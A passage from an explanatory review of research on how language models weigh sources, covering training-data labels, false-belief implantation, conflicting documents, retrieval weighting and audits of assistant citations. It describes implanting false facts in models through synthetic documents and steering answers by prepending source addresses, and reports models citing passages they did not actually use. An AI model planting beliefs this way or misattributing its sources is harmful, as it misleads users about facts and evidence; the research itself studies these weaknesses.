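In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages to find out why longer prompts help. They generated symbol sequences from 32 combinations of grammar rules and, for some models, labelled each training sequence with the combination that had produced it. Given the first five symbols of a new sequence and no label, a model trained without labels completed it correctly 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, both succeeded about 82 percent of the time. The models trained with labels were worse at working out the grammar from a few symbols.

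A short question about a death toll also gives a model few clues about which kind of source to draw on. If the result from artificial grammars holds for real text, labels could make a model worse at answering such questions.

Part of the benefit of web addresses seems to come from knowing the publisher. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested the two parts of the address separately. The average score was 46.7 with no address, 46.9 with only the part after the domain, 47.2 with only the domain, and 47.7 with the whole address. The part after the domain often contains words from the page's title, so it helps the model predict the text for reasons that have little to do with the source.

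Addresses let a model learn which source makes which claim about a disputed fact. Suppose again that 80 passages in a corpus give 12 deaths and 20 give 74, and that each passage comes with its source's address. A model that fitted this corpus perfectly would give 12 after the news agency's address and 74 after the human-rights group's. Without an address, it would still assign a probability of 0.8 to 12 and 0.2 to 74. Someone who puts an address before the user's question can therefore choose the answer, and the user may never know the address was there.

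*MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the origin of news articles during training. It suggests that publication dates could similarly help with questions such as "Who is the president?", whose correct answer changes over time. The death toll in the demonstration has only one correct value, which a label can't supply.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

If training doesn't reveal which source is right, a model might still learn true statements more easily than scattered errors, because true statements fit together. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another all errors on a given type of problem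 followed the same false rule.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Imagine a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and splits the other 50 percent equally among ten wrong answers. It favours neither right nor wrong answers overall, but the correct answer beats any single wrong one by ten to one, so the model gets a perfect score. The revised paper instead measures

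share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. The imaginary model gets a share of 50 percent, which correctly indicates no preference.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 87.4 percent of pairs, but the correct solution's share of the probability was only 59.0 percent. Smaller models preferred the correct solution in 72 to 89 percent of pairs, yet its share was below 50 percent, partly because these models gave some probability to answers that never appeared in training. With a single false rule, the share was just under 50 percent at every model size, mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts get higher probabilities.

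Krestnikov then trained larger models on a new set of problems and added a third kind of error, in which a digit in the problem determines the wrong answer through a fixed table. The share for the correct answer was as follows:

| Errors in the training data | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Determined by a digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
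| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The models slightly favored the correct answer, but only when they couldn't predict the errors. The 43 percent could reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than adoption of the false system, and the correct answer still had a higher probability than the specific wrong one chosen by the digit. In one exception to the pattern, a false rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem, and the correct answer's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov doesn't know why.

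The first version of the paper, from March 2026, attributed the preference for truth to compression. It argued that a model that predicts text well has in effect found a short description of it, and that random errors are hard to describe briefly. If so, errors that follow a false rule should be at a greater disadvantage when the rule takes more space to store. Krestnikov tested rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored constants, and the correct answer's share did not rise. The revised paper keeps compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

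Repetition had a much larger effect than truth. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, a model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. This rose to 90 percent of pairs when the false rule supplied 80 percent of the solutions. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

These results carry over only in part to contested facts. Correct answers in mathematics probably have an advantage because they all follow the same rules, so learning one helps a model predict the next. Contested death tolls follow no such rules, so how often each number appears in the training data will probably matter more.

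The result for false rules is easier to apply. If a ministry always announces about a sixth of the hospitals' count, a model could learn that rule. Outlets that repeat one official account make consistent errors too. Truth-discovery methods also show that consistency alone can't distinguish a true account from a coherent false one.

Krestnikov tried a similar test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they didn't filter out these errors either. With random replacements, there were too many possible wrong versions to measure this percentage. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

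### False facts, named sources and warnings

Krestnikov's problems don't include a named source. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether named sources matter, using a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The study used 24 false claims, some plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022) and others absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). For each claim, another language model wrote about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers then continued training Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

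The researchers measured belief by what the model did. If training had taught a model to believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, for example, it should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. The model treated most of the plausible claims as true in such tests and defended them through four rounds of debate with another model. It often rejected the absurd claims when the researchers asked it to examine them critically.

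To test whether the source mattered, the team rewrote the documents for the same claims in several ways. One version named well-known, credible people and institutions, another named believable fictional ones, and a third named none. The source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the researchers can't tell which change mattered.

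This is the most direct follow-up to the experiment with random tags, but its result suggests the opposite. Two differences in design could explain this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had just taught their model which tag to trust, while Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever reputations Llama had learned in its original training. All 40,000 documents also agreed, which may have instilled the belief so strongly that a better source made little difference. The test shows that a prestigious name adds little to a large, unanimous set of documents, but it leaves open what happens when a credible source contradicts a dubious one.

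The team also began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed exactly which details were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it should trust the documents, it easily recognised them as false. It could assess the source, but either didn't do so during training or absorbed the claims anyway.

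Labels did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation included an instruction that identified the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that the model had learned the claims as part of a role and kept them separate from its ordinary answers.

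These results matter for developers who would rather label propaganda than delete it, because a label saying an article comes from a state-controlled outlet may not stop a model from learning the article's claims. The same could be true of a fact-check that repeats a rumour at length before rejecting it, though Slocum and colleagues tested documents that argued for the false claim throughout.

A claim's initial plausibility mattered more than its source. A measure of the probability Llama assigned to each claim before the extra training explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most tests. Belief in the false claims usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the absurd ones needed more. Death tolls of 12 and 74 are both plausible, so either should be fairly easy to implant.

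Developers can also train a model to trust a particular channel. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on many false facts, each placed inside a special tag before a document that assumed it was true, so that the model would treat any new claim inside the tag like something it had learned in pretraining. On some tests this worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately, and on others it fell short, but the success rate kept rising as the researchers added more training facts. Here the researchers chose the trusted source, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues left the model to infer it from each tag's track record.

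### From laboratory models to commercial ones

Artificial facts make it easier to identify causes, because models have learned nothing about "xyz" beforehand and a random tag has no reputation or writing style. The experiment with tags therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model to weight sources differently, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 has learned to discount RT or trust Reuters.

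Commercial training data may leave out the publisher's name, because developers often keep only the body of an article. Some now add it back. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with a label before each example, including its type, language, domain and source. The labels were meant to make training more efficient, but the model could in principle also use them to learn which sources tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. Whether it did is unknown, and outsiders can't tell whether the makers of GPT and Claude use such labels.

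Several of the effects don't fade as models grow, at least over the range of sizes tested. The effect of the tags was stronger in larger models, and Slocum and colleagues found that models with up to 72 billion parameters absorbed false claims at least as well as smaller ones. They also trained OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1 models on artificial conversations, and the results were especially strong for the largest. But the advantage of correct mathematics over random errors did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, so models may not get better at filtering out errors just by getting larger.

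The amounts of text in the experiments are harder to compare with those in ordinary pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per false claim, and these made up about half of the extra training. The same documents would make up about one in 300,000 tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, where other pages might contradict them. Commercial models also go through extensive post-training, which could strengthen or weaken any source weights they have learned. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which cues can change a model's beliefs than about how much each cue matters in a commercial model.

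The Chinese state media study came closer to real conditions because Waight and colleagues trained a model on real articles. But they changed the articles and not the publisher's name, so their result can't separate the source's influence from the text's. An open developer could test the source's influence by training two copies of a model on the same disputed news reports, but swapping the attributions in one copy's training data so that the ministry's figures are credited to the human-rights group and the group's figures to the ministry.

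## Answer-time experiments: how models choose between conflicting documents

Researchers have to train a model twice to test the effect of swapping the ministry's name with the human-rights group's in a training corpus. The same swap requires no retraining at answer time, because the conflicting documents are in the prompt and researchers only have to change the label above each one. If the model's answer changes with the label, the model has a source preference.

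*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study of this kind, gave models a controversial yes-or-no question and two paragraphs without source labels, one supporting each answer. It recorded which paragraph the model's answer followed, and examined the relevance and style of the text but not who had published it.

### Invented people and invented sources

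Because a model may have already learned the facts about real events in training, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used only fictional ones in *Whose Facts Win?*. They changed one detail at a time in records of 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. One record might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986 and the other as August 14, 1987, with everything else identical. The sources were also fictional, and included government agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

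The researchers showed both records to 13 open models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and asked each model to pick answer A or B. They read off the probability the model gave to each letter, once without sources and once with a source above each record. The preference score is the difference:

score = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 62 percent when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user. The score is then 12 points in the registry's favour. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias toward a particular date. Many models are also biased toward an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. Without sources, the models chose the altered details between 49 and 54 percent of the time, which suggests the two versions were about equally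 plausible.

All 13 models favoured a record with a named source over one with none. Among named sources, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, and 11 of the 13 models favoured both over private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Personal traits mattered much less, though most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles.

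The pattern held when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, even when no sources were given and they had no basis for preferring either record.

The models' preference for government sources may be partly reasonable. The researchers matched each kind of record with a suitable agency, such as a civil registry for a person, and civil registries are where officials record dates of birth. The models may have been deferring to the body that keeps the record rather than to governments in general. The experiment doesn't include cases where the agency has a stake in the answer, such as a ministry reporting how many people its own police killed.

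### When the same record appears twice

Repeating a record was enough to reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and supported the users' version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference score |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the record | 33.90 points |
| One user, whose record appears twice | 30.04 points |
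| Two users named above a single record | 6.17 points |

A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it changed the score by 30 points and made every model favour the social media version. Naming a second user above a single record does add a source, but it had only a fifth of that effect. A model that counted independent sources would respond to the second user but not to the second copy. The repetition bias was strong enough that models mostly chose a repeated record with no source over a single record with a named one.

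Developers remove many duplicates before training, but a search can still return duplicates at answer time. If it returns three reprints of the agency's story and one copy of the human-rights group's list, repetition favors the agency's figure of 12, regardless of how the model judges the two sources.

Deleting the second copy would have solved the problem in the experiment. The researchers point out that deleting copies is harder in a real collection, where the wording varies, and that it would be wrong to delete matching documents without considering their sources, since two hospitals can report the same number independently.

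The researchers also instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

Extra training worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, as a teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

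0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student when repeating a record changes its answer.

The training examples named newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when agencies conflicted with social media users, while the student model's preference for the agencies rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. When an agency conflicted with a record without a source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the preference for the agency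 fell from 29.6 to 21.5.

This remedy preserves the teacher's preferences, whether or not they were justified. It also teaches the student to ignore copies, but not how much weight to give a second independent source.

### Well-known outlets under swapped names

Real news outlets such as the BBC and Fox News have reputations that fictional newspapers lack. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. In one experiment they wrote pairs of news articles with the same content, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked the models which article had higher journalistic standards. If the models judged only the content, no outlet would win much more than half of its comparisons.

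Many models, particularly the larger ones, clearly preferred some outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly. The researchers suggest that this agreement comes from the web text the models share. But the rankings aren't explained by how many documents in ten pretraining corpora contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high.

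The same team then used real coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. Each model had to choose one of the three articles. With the outlets' names hidden, the models tended not to choose the right-leaning articles, and showing the names strengthened this tendency. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and a right-leaning article under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet had a good chance of being chosen. Smaller models from the same developers chose more evenly.

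Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at citations, which determine where an assistant's readers can go next. They wrote 1,340 questions about events in 2024 and gave each model one left-leaning and one right-leaning article to answer from. If L and R are the numbers of citations to each side, their index is

(L − R) / (L + R) × 100

All five models leaned modestly to the left, with indexes from 4.97 to 10.64. GPT-4o's index of 9.15 means that 54.6 percent of its citations went to the left-leaning articles and 45.4 percent to the right-leaning ones. Most of the lean disappeared when the researchers removed the outlets' names. Swapping the names instead moved the index by about the same amount again, nearly reversing the lean. Ordinary search methods, which match the text of a page to the question, had indexes between −2.84 and 1.64 on the same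 articles.

The models also seemed much better at recognizing an outlet's politics than at judging an article's politics from its text. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 63.6 percent of the time from the text alone and 99.8 percent from the outlet's name alone. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the correct answers came from AllSides' ratings of whole outlets, so the test with names alone mostly checks whether a model can reproduce those ratings.

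Similar citation patterns appear in *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), which gave models a list of ten sources. Of these, ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN. Gemini cited sources outside the list 99.4 percent of the time, so its result is weak evidence of its leaning.

### Preferences that depend on the subject

Some of the models' preferences vary with the subject, as a source's reliability does. When Khan and colleagues asked models to recommend research papers, the models chose papers labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 percent of the time when it was computer vision. In the shopping tests, the models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97 percent of the time for electronics and 51 percent of the time for groceries. The effect was weaker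 for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover all subjects.

There were odd exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation.

The form of a source's name could also matter. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons that used its full name, but in only 53 percent of those that used its X account name, @apfactcheck. The model had apparently failed to connect the two names. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit such confusion by choosing names that resemble a trusted outlet's.

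### Asking a model what it trusts

The evidence suggests that asking models about their source preferences is unreliable, although it would be easier than running experiments. Wan, Wallace and Klein found little correlation between the paragraphs that models described as convincing and those that their answers followed.

Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices in 195 cases, each combining one model with one pair of source types. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the choices but was stronger. In 38 cases, the model significantly favoured one kind of source when asked and the other when resolving a conflict. Khan and colleagues report similar reversals. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked, but those with more followers when choosing articles.

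So if the human-rights group asks an assistant whether it trusts ministries more than independent monitors, the answer is poor evidence of what the assistant will do with the two death tolls. Khan and colleagues conclude that auditors need to test models under conditions close to actual use.

Telling a model to be fair also does little to reduce political bias. In the AllSides experiment, an instruction not to favour any outlet made little difference, and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations in one version, and in another told the models to analyse each document's political bias first. Both instructions strengthened the lean in nearly all cases.

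The models could follow more specific instructions. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest 48.4 percent of the time. This rose to 70 percent when they told it to prioritise price. Perhaps this instruction worked better than "do not be biased" because it defines the right choice, so the model doesn't have to decide what an unbiased choice would be.

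### Reporting the disagreement

Many of these experiments force a model to choose, but an assistant can also report both sides of a conflict, such as two different death tolls. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do something similar. It splits an answer into separate claims and uses a language model to compare each claim with each document. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A second measure, of the conflict's severity, is the share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict the claim.

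Suppose a search returns three documents that give 12 deaths and one that gives 74. The answer "reports range from 12 to 74" has no conflict, because partial support counts and all four documents support part of it. "12 people died" is a conflicting claim with a severity of 0.25, and "74 people died" has a severity of 0.75. The second answer therefore scores worse, even if the three documents that give 12 are reprints of one story. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable.

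Three models received the documents on 100 disputed questions and wrote a three-paragraph report on each question. On average, 51 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were conflicting, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54 percent for Qwen3-32B. With detailed instructions to hedge, attribute statements and point out disagreements, the averages were 50, 51 and 56 percent.

The scores may understate how much the instructions helped. A report that gives the ministry's figure in one sentence and the group's in the next is balanced as a whole, but the method may split it into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicting. The researchers suggest this could explain why the most detailed instructions didn't help more.

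Telling a model exactly where its answer conflicted with the documents helped more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts. Among the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

One spoiled answer was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model first agreed with the answer key that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but changed its answer after noticing that several authoritative-looking documents said chewing it was illegal too. Learning that documents disagree doesn't help a model decide which to believe.

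### Does reasoning help?

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reason step by step before answering can see through a weak source or a repeated claim. They used factual questions that the models had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading context attributed to sources of low credibility (such as friends), medium credibility (such as blogs) or high credibility (such as academic papers and well-known news outlets). Sources of medium or high credibility misled the models more than those of low credibility did.

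The table shows the models' accuracy on the facts they had learned least securely, as measured by how well they answered related questions. Before the researchers added the misleading context, every model's accuracy was above 99 percent.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 79.2% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 | 75.2% | 59.3% | 84.1% |
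| OLMo 2 | 80.3% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 77.8% | always reasons | 84.7% |

Instructions to reason step by step made all three ordinary models more likely to accept the misleading context. Qwen3-Thinking, which its developers trained to reason, did only slightly better than the ordinary Qwen3. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer helped in three of the four cases. These percentages leave out questions that a model declined to answer, and Qwen3-Thinking declined more often when its knowledge was insecure.

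Deferring to an academic paper was a mistake in this experiment because the researchers had planted the misleading material. In ordinary use, a model often has good reason to change its answer when a paper contradicts its memory. The experiment shows that credible-looking labels can mislead a reasoning model, but it doesn't show that models should ignore them.

Training a model to reason can also change which sources it favours. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same version of Llama, one with Meta's post-training and one that DeepSeek had trained on examples of reasoning. The two models differed markedly in which sources they preferred, so these preferences can't come from pretraining alone.

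The experiments that swap or vary source names used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested are mostly small. These results therefore don't show how strong the preferences are in the largest current models. Khan's and Dai's teams both found stronger preferences in larger models of the same family, which is a reason not to expect the preferences to disappear with size.

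### Retrieval systems with explicit source weights

Some researchers have tried to replace these hidden preferences with weights that people can read. A simple way is to tell the model how credible each document is, which *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls credibility-aware generation. The system labels each retrieved document as high or low in credibility based on its source's reputation, and the developers train the model to take the labels into account.

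Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that many sources have no established reputation and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Their own system, RA-RAG, estimates reliability by comparing sources with one another. It is a form of truth discovery in which a language model reads the documents. Before the system goes into use, it works through a set of factual questions as follows:

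1. It gives every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, it searches each source separately and has the model answer from that source's documents alone. If the source has nothing relevant, the answer should be "I don't know".
3. It groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights behind each group, and accepts the answer with the highest total.
4. It sets each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out every "I don't know".
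5. It turns this into a new weight, v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the weights settle.

Step 2 needs an extra check because a model may answer from memory, and the system would then credit the source for what the model already knew. Llama 3 gave the correct answer 26 percent of the time even when the documents were irrelevant. A second program therefore compares each answer with the documents and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", which reduced that rate to 4 percent.

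When a user asks a question, the system goes through its sources from most to least reliable until it has answers from four of them, then takes a weighted vote. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Three of six sources had an answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018. The third, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave November 2017. The formula turns these reliabilities into weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct answer, November 2017, wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

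The researchers tested the system with nine artificial sources. Some were right 90 percent of the time, and the others, which they call adversaries, only 10 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to real search queries:

| Method | 1 adversary | 4 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2 | 45.8 | 29.4 |
| One vote per source | 74.0 | 63.4 | 32.7 |
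| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| True reliabilities known | 74.5 | 69.9 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that knew the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries. It begins with a majority vote, which worked here because the researchers made the sources independent and had each source that answered falsely pick one of nine false answers at random. If all nine sources answer a question, the true answer gets 2.5 votes on average (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1), while each false answer gets about 0.7. If the seven adversaries had agreed on their false answers, the shared falsehood would have received about 6.3 votes.

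Reprints of a news agency's story share its errors in this way. RA-RAG doesn't check for copying, so it has the same weakness as the simpler truth-discovery methods.

Hwang and colleagues also tried their method on real sources. They took statements by two politicians from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and posts by an X account that shares breaking news, and had a model check each one against Google News results. The method estimated that one politician was right 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent according to PolitiFact, and the other 53.9 percent, compared with 60.6 percent. For the X account, the estimate was 66.0 percent, and the researchers' own count was 73.8 percent.

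These estimates are close, but the search results may have included the fact-checkers' verdicts, in which case the method was partly copying the answers it was tested against. PolitiFact also selects statements that seem to need checking, so the percentages don't describe everything the politicians said. The researchers expect the method to be less useful on specialised topics, which have few other sources to compare. They also warn that a reliable account could be hacked and keep its high weight until the next update.

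Later systems get their scores in similar ways. *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other search results. The paper acknowledges that this can fail when most of the results are unreliable, but describes such cases as rare. They may be more common for events covered mainly by state-controlled outlets.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a prior estimate of its source's reliability, a term missing from the original retrieval formula. If the ministry's press release has a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, its score is 0.45. The group's list, with a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, would score 0.48 and rank above it. With a reliability of 0.7, the list would score 0.42 and rank below. The group could challenge that 0.7 if it were published, but it can't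 challenge a preference hidden in a model's parameters.

### Reasonable preference or prejudice?

Some of the preferences in these experiments are hard to defend, whatever one thinks of the media. Khan and colleagues found that models often judged an outlet differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year, though both contain the same information. By contrast, it is reasonable to favour a medical journal for medical papers, because its editors and reviewers know the subject.

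The preference for left-leaning outlets is harder to judge because neither Khan's nor Dai's team measured how accurate the outlets were. The models may have been favouring more accurate reporting, a better reputation, or a political side. Khan and colleagues decline to say whether source preferences are desirable. They write that these preferences could help users find high-quality sources in some settings and "inhibit unbiased discovery" in others.

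Dai and colleagues call the lean a bias and want models to choose citations by the relevance of the content. But they reject hiding the outlets' names, because names help separate reputable journalism from unverified claims. These positions are difficult to combine. Human judges rated the left-leaning and right-leaning articles as equally relevant in 94 percent of the pairs they checked, so relevance would rarely give a model a reason to cite one over the other. If a model may use names to detect unreliable outlets, it needs some evidence of reliability other than the outlets' politics.

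Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but write that there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" to which developers should align models. Institutions can be influenced by the interests they are supposed to oversee, and members of marginalised groups can be more credible than an official account of what happened to them. The researchers also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always ranks newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favoured *Pravda*.

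The results for medical journals show that models can adjust their trust to a source's expertise. None of these experiments tests whether models also trust a source less when it has something to hide, as an interior ministry may when it counts the people its police killed.

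## Audits of deployed assistants: which sources they cite

Researchers chose what the model read in the experiments on conflicting documents, but the company's search system selects what a deployed assistant reads. Outsiders mostly see only the answer and its links, so auditors ask an assistant a fixed set of questions, record the links in each answer, and count how often each website appears.

### How an audit works

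Audits need to ask each question more than once, because the same question can bring up different pages a minute later. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each. With GPT-5.5, the 20 runs retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question, and 44.5 percent of those pages turned up in only one run. One user who asks about the demonstration might therefore get the human-rights group's list of 74 names, while the next gets only reprints of the agency's story.

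Auditors often compare two lists of sources by their Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten pages with three in common have a similarity of 3/17, or 0.18. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions twice. The sources from the two runs had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above those results) and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

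The cited sources also change over time, so an audit describes a product at a particular date. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) repeated their questions after two months and found that only 18 percent of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45 percent for ordinary search.

Many auditors use the interfaces that companies sell to software developers because they are easier to automate than the public website, but the results can differ a lot from the website's. Jiang's team ran its questions through OpenAI's developer interface and through Google Search. Together, the two returned only 26.2 percent of the pages and 48.7 percent of the websites that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5.5.

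The team also read the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser, which includes its search queries. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.5 searched only in English in 69.6 percent of runs. An audit that only counted links would show an English-language slant in the sources, but not that the slant began with the query.

### What a citation can prove

Readers can check a statement by following its link, but the model may have got the statement elsewhere. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between a correct citation, where the page supports the statement, and a faithful one, where the model used the page to produce the statement. A model that learned the figure of 12 deaths in training could write 12 first and then link to any page that contains the number.

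Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how open models with 7 billion parameters choose which passage to cite. A model answered a question using five passages and cited one of them. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

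The ordinary model moved its citation to the altered passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on a fourth set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. This conclusion is too strong, because the test measures how easily planted words attract a citation, and ordinary pages contain no planted words. The test does show that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited.

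Commercial systems also cite pages that contribute little. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) split AI Overviews into single statements and estimated the probability that each cited page supported them. The average was 22 percentage points lower for social media and forum pages than for the other pages cited in the same answers, and 5 points higher for Wikipedia. The method compares texts and can't trace where a statement came from, but the results suggest that a list of links can look more varied than the answer is.

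Systems also read pages that they don't cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined logs of about 14,000 answers. Perplexity's models typically visited ten relevant pages and cited five. OpenAI's logs listed hardly any pages beyond those cited, but 7 percent of the citations didn't appear in the logs, so the researchers suspect that the logs were incomplete.

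AI assistants sometimes cite pages that don't support their statements. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 98,020 statements against the pages cited for them. The pages didn't address 7.0 percent of the statements, and they contradicted or gave conflicting support for another 4.1 percent. Citing better-rated sources did little to reduce these problems.

Grossman's team found an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't happened yet. The overview cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. A citation count would count every cited page equally.

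### Which sites the assistants cite

Google's ordinary search results, AI Overviews and Gemini draw on quite different pages. In Grossman's audit of 11,500 questions from December 2025, the average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and only 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Random variation can't explain these differences, because repeated runs of the same product gave much more similar results. But on a smaller set of questions, Google's ordinary results differed even more from Bing's, so search products can draw on different pages even without AI.

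Huang and colleagues compared the types of source behind answers to 11,000 real search queries. They used GPT-4o mini with web search to represent OpenAI:

| Share of citations or results | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | GPT-4o mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
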